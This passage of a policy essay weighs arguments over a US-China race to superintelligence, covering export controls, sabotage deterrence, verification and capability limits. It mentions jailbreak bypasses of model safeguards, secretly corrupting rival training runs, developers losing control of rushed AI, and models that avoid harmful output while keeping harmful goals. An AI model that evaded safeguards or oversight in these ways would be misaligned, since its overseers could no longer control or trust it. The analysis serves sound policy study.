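Amodei gave his fullest account of the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend one another against AI-enabled attacks, and spread the benefits of AI, for example by approving new drugs jointly. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

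The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". These terms are more generous than Amodei's 2024 offer, in which he asked countries to support a strategy for promoting democracy. But an autocrat might have to give up about as much as before, since members couldn't use AI to suppress dissent.

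Amodei says little about who would control the models. Forethought's proposed consortium would give member governments votes over a shared project, whereas members of Amodei's coalition would share chips, intelligence and defenses. An ally could join, run its hospitals and army on American AI, and have no say if the US government decided to cut off its access.

### How fast would AI shift the balance of power?

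Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). Ding, who has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, mainly objects that such technologies take a long time to change the balance of power. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, says a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

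Ding also doubts that China would make better use of AI than the United States if both had equally good systems. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. He finds that China also lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work. If he is right, Amodei's bipolar world would be less favorable to China than Amodei supposes.

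AI that improves itself might spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed new wires and machines and redesigned factories, while a better model can reach existing computers within hours and may help reorganize the work. Ding concedes that self-improvement could make AI different, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes, and he expects whole economies and armies to find the adjustment much harder. One reader replied that Ding still wasn't taking seriously how much AI might improve in a short time.

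Computer security already offers an example of AI spreading quickly. According to Anthropic, access to its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A short lead probably matters most in hacking and computer security because the work happens entirely on computers, whereas a drone army also needs factories, spare parts and commanders who know how to use it. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, RAND's Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to sort nations into stronger and weaker ones, but say this may take longer than some enthusiasts claim.

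Ding also complains that the decisive moment keeps moving later. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and 16 months later Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding says he has heard that AGI is two years away ever since he began working on AI governance in 2017. His complaint about Anthropic's urgency is fair, although Amodei's original forecast runs to the end of 2027 and hasn't been proved wrong yet.

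The date matters because the drawbacks of export controls grow over time. The controls encourage China to develop its own chips and to build supply chains that later controls can't reach. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, Ding thinks those drawbacks matter more and the benefits shrink. Amodei says he would oppose selling chips to China even on a much longer timeline, because China is determined to make its own either way. Huawei's weak output so far suggests that the controls haven't quickly produced a Chinese substitute, but it is little evidence of whether China will have one by 2036.

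Ding calls the choice between democratic leadership and entrenched authoritarianism false. He argues that China could stay close to the US in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet failed to spread democracy. He also thinks it is fanciful to speak of purely American or purely Chinese AI, since the American company Perplexity offers its customers a Chinese model. 404 Media made a similar complaint in 2025 in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, describing Amodei's choice as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Anthropic could answer that the danger lies in what AI lets the Chinese government do to its own citizens, whether or not other countries copy it. But American leadership alone wouldn't prevent that, because China could automate much of its surveillance with models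 a year or two behind the best.

Ding also isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. Anthropic argues that a close contest would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to slow down.

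Ding argues against Anthropic by citing a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors sometimes makes a race safer. That result is about the number of competitors rather than the size of the lead, so it supports him only loosely. He has a stronger point about chips, which might one day help verify an AI agreement by reporting how their owners use them. China has less reason to accept such a system if the United States won't sell it the chips.

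### The United States as coalition leader

In 2026 the US government departed from Amodei's plan by loosening its controls on chip sales to China. At Davos in January, Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*. Nvidia says that cutting China off would create long-term competitors and reduce American influence, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports.

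Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including citizens of allied countries, access to its two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

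Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which keep users from reaching the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one narrow case and that rival models without such restrictions could do similar things. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britain from using the best American models. Others thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

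Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only after an outside assessment and with protection against political favoritism, and the June order had neither. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether it was motivated by safety or hostility to Anthropic. *Lawfare* recounted in October that the government first allowed release to selected partners and then lifted the restrictions, and that the models returned on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear why officials had changed their minds.

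Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told security agencies to develop a test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. But in late June, under government pressure, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers vetted by officials, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

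The episode showed allies a weakness in the coalition. When Amodei had lunch with G7 leaders in France on June 17, the US government was still barring their citizens from his company's best models. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats the new American rules as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on. An ally that helps deny chips to China gives up trade and risks retaliation, so it needs confidence that the United States won't suddenly withdraw the AI it promised in return. Without that confidence, the ally has good reason to pay for its own models or keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. Amodei could fix this by adding guaranteed access to the coalition's terms, but the US government would have to agree to be bound by them.

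The Pentagon has also challenged the limits that Amodei wants to place on democratic governments. It insisted on using Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but the company asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a California court had ruled that a parallel one was unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026).

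## The case that racing makes war and concentrated power more likely

Aschenbrenner and Amodei see a race as dangerous but necessary, while Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are better reasons not to race. They assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and care most about their own survival. If these assumptions hold, they argue, the side falling behind may attack, the developers may lose control of an AI they built in a hurry, and a few people may gain unchecked power inside the winning state.

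A state has to avoid all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, for example, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 51%. People who reject the assumptions can worry less about the dangers, but they also lose the main reason to race. Katzke and Futerman don't object to seeking a general lead in technology, which they say doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

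### Attack by the side falling behind

If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a reason to attack while those weapons still worked. Katzke and Futerman think China might try a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, with hackers or conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war.

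Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking a Chinese attack. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat. The United States might try to hide its project, but the data centers and their electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time for safety. Proponents of racing can answer the first point by saying that China doesn't understand yet but soon will, and that the United States should get far ahead in the meantime. But China might still attack once it did understand.

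In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect states to attack a rival's bid for dominance, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would start by spying and could then secretly corrupt its rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly hack the power plants or cooling systems of data centers, and finally bomb the data centers. Burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A government that expected sabotage would therefore have little reason to try for dominance.

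*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends preparing better cyberattacks to reduce the need for missile strikes, and building data centers far from cities to limit the harm if strikes happen. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could escalate into war, and that the standoff would become unstable if AI projects became hard to hack, because a state could then stop a rival's project only by bombing it. AI projects could become hard to hack soon, since the best AI models are already helping programmers fix security flaws. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear program without starting a war, but Iran, unlike the US and China, had no nuclear weapons. Sabotage might delay superintelligence, but it seems unlikely to keep the peace for long.

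### Losing control of a rushed project

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race argument's own assumptions make developers more likely to lose control of a superintelligence and make that loss more harmful, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, but the faster it improved, the less time researchers would have to develop new ways to control it. Competition would add to the risk by drawing people and money away from safety work.

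Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working at once. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

Aschenbrenner would use a large American lead to slow down and work on safety. But a lead large enough to allow a long pause may also be large enough to frighten China into attacking. A small lead is less provocative but leaves less time for safety. A lead in between, of a year or so, may be safe if it buys time without threatening China's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner can't easily accept this solution, because he thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

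### Power inside the winning state

Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States stayed a liberal democracy. They doubt it would, because the people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the army as they had over China. That would make a coup much easier. Building the AI quickly and in secret would also leave the public little say in its use.

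Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles and how to make an AI follow them could take longer than a race allows. They suspect no limits would be strong enough, in which case the best Americans could hope for might be "enlightened despotism".

This makes an American victory less valuable, but it doesn't make a Chinese victory just as good. American democracy might survive a project with good safeguards, whereas a Chinese project would start under one-party rule. Amodei could accept most of the argument and still want the US to win, provided his proposed legal limits on surveillance and propaganda took effect before the AI arrived.

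### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Even if racing is this dangerous, each state might still race because stopping alone would leave it worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

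The risk of losing control can turn one game into the other. Suppose the outcomes have these values for a state:

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 4 if it keeps control of the AI, 0 if it doesn't | 1 |

With no risk of losing control, racing is always the better choice. It is worth 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. At a 50% risk of losing control, racing while the rival restrains is worth 2 on average. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is then worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, so the rival must be more than 50% likely to restrain.

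If the value of both sides racing stays at 1, restraint is the better choice when the probability p that the rival restrains is greater than 1/(4r), where r is the risk. At a 40% risk, the rival has to be more than 62.5% likely to restrain. At 25% or below, restraint isn't the better choice even if the rival is certain to restrain. Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. Restraint is then the better choice once the rival is about 11% likely to restrain, so the decision depends heavily on how bad one thinks racing is.

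Another of their examples shows how a government could race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think the United States has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If they care only about national survival, and consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. They would hold back if the chance of China building it fell below 10%, so an agreement would have to convince them that the chance was that low.

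Leaders may also value dominance more than their citizens do, because they would hold most of the power that came with victory while everyone would share the risk. If a leader values a controlled victory at 8 instead of 4, racing alone is worth 4 even at a 50% risk, and racing is always the better choice again. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. This objection makes leaders harder to trust and gives citizens no reason to support a race.

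### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark thinks trust matters less, because he expects both sides to lose if either one builds AGI. He calls the contest Amodei wants a "suicide race", mainly because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He complains that companies mostly train their models not to produce harmful output, which doesn't ensure that the models have no harmful goals. If he is right, a government has nothing to gain from building AGI, even if its rival is racing.

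Tegmark would allow "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, such as finding new drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to show numerically that it was safe, much as jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. The rules would cover the development as well as the sale of AI that might be uncontrollable. Once the United States and China both had such rules, they could press other countries to follow. Tegmark would accept waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

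People who think AGI can be built safely reply that developers don't need a proof, because they can combine several imperfect safeguards and test each generation of AI before building the next. One reader of Tegmark's essay argued that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. Someone who thinks authoritarianism is much more likely might accept some risk of losing control. But winning the race wouldn't help democracy if the winner couldn't control its AI.

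The comparison with jet engines also has a problem, because engineers learned how often engines fail by running many of them, and nobody can collect such figures for superintelligence without building it. Tegmark's standard might therefore amount to an indefinite ban. It also wouldn't be easy to enforce, since a tool that writes excellent software could help its owner build AGI.

### Is China's government racing for superintelligence?

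Tegmark says an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one. So far, there is little public evidence that China's government is racing for superintelligence. Transformer found that Beijing's main AI strategy doesn't mention the goal. President Xi said in November that China and the United States should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence by itself, because a government running a secret project might say the same.

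China's actions are more informative. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. This suggests Beijing wants influence and widespread use of its AI, which it could pursue without building superintelligence first.

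The evidence from chips is mixed on whether China is racing to build AI as fast as it can. Roytburg lists looser American chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. Two months later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could already buy, because it was trying to build its own. A government racing that hard would probably buy every good chip it could get.

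China is competing hard in AI, and its companies could support a state project if Beijing ordered one. But the public evidence doesn't show that China has a crash program to build superintelligence. That weakens the case for an American sprint now, since a sprint could persuade Beijing to start such a program.

### Could the two sides check on each other?

Amodei sees no way to persuade autocracies to stop developing AI. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement that covers only superintelligence. They draw on research suggesting that arms control usually fails because inspectors see either too little to catch cheating or so much that they learn military secrets. Inspection works best if a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it.

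Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. It would need enormous data centers visible to satellites, and employees could report cheating. Auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could also check compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival complied.

A ban on superintelligence projects would be hard to enforce because commercial projects look much the same. The leading American companies develop more capable AI through successive versions of products they sell, so inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary training run became a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking compliance would also get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less compute. A limit on a model's size or measured ability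 would be easier to enforce than a ban based on its purpose.

Still, Amodei doubts China's willingness more than the technology, and Katzke and Futerman agree that political will is the bigger obstacle. In September Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's promises, and then a global alert system. This would test his pessimism about China without asking either side to give up its lead first.

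### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence. The Chinese government used the term "AI" in its statement (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

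Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

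Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention this, and neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

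That same week, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel could reduce one risk of war by keeping one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But the two governments haven't agreed to limit how capable their AI becomes or to let anyone inspect their data centers, so neither has much new reason to believe the other would hold back.

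### Limits proposed by the AI companies

American AI companies have gone further than their government. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

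Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, and companies could loosen those limits as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. Altman had told the Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

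Anthropic responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for doing tasks such as coding well. Companies could game a perplexity limit, and the limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. A model might then stay within the limit while getting much better at AI research, the ability most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

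Amodei's proposed principles for legislation also include a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But an American law or an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese developers. A long stop at a limit could use up the American lead unless Chinese companies stopped there too.
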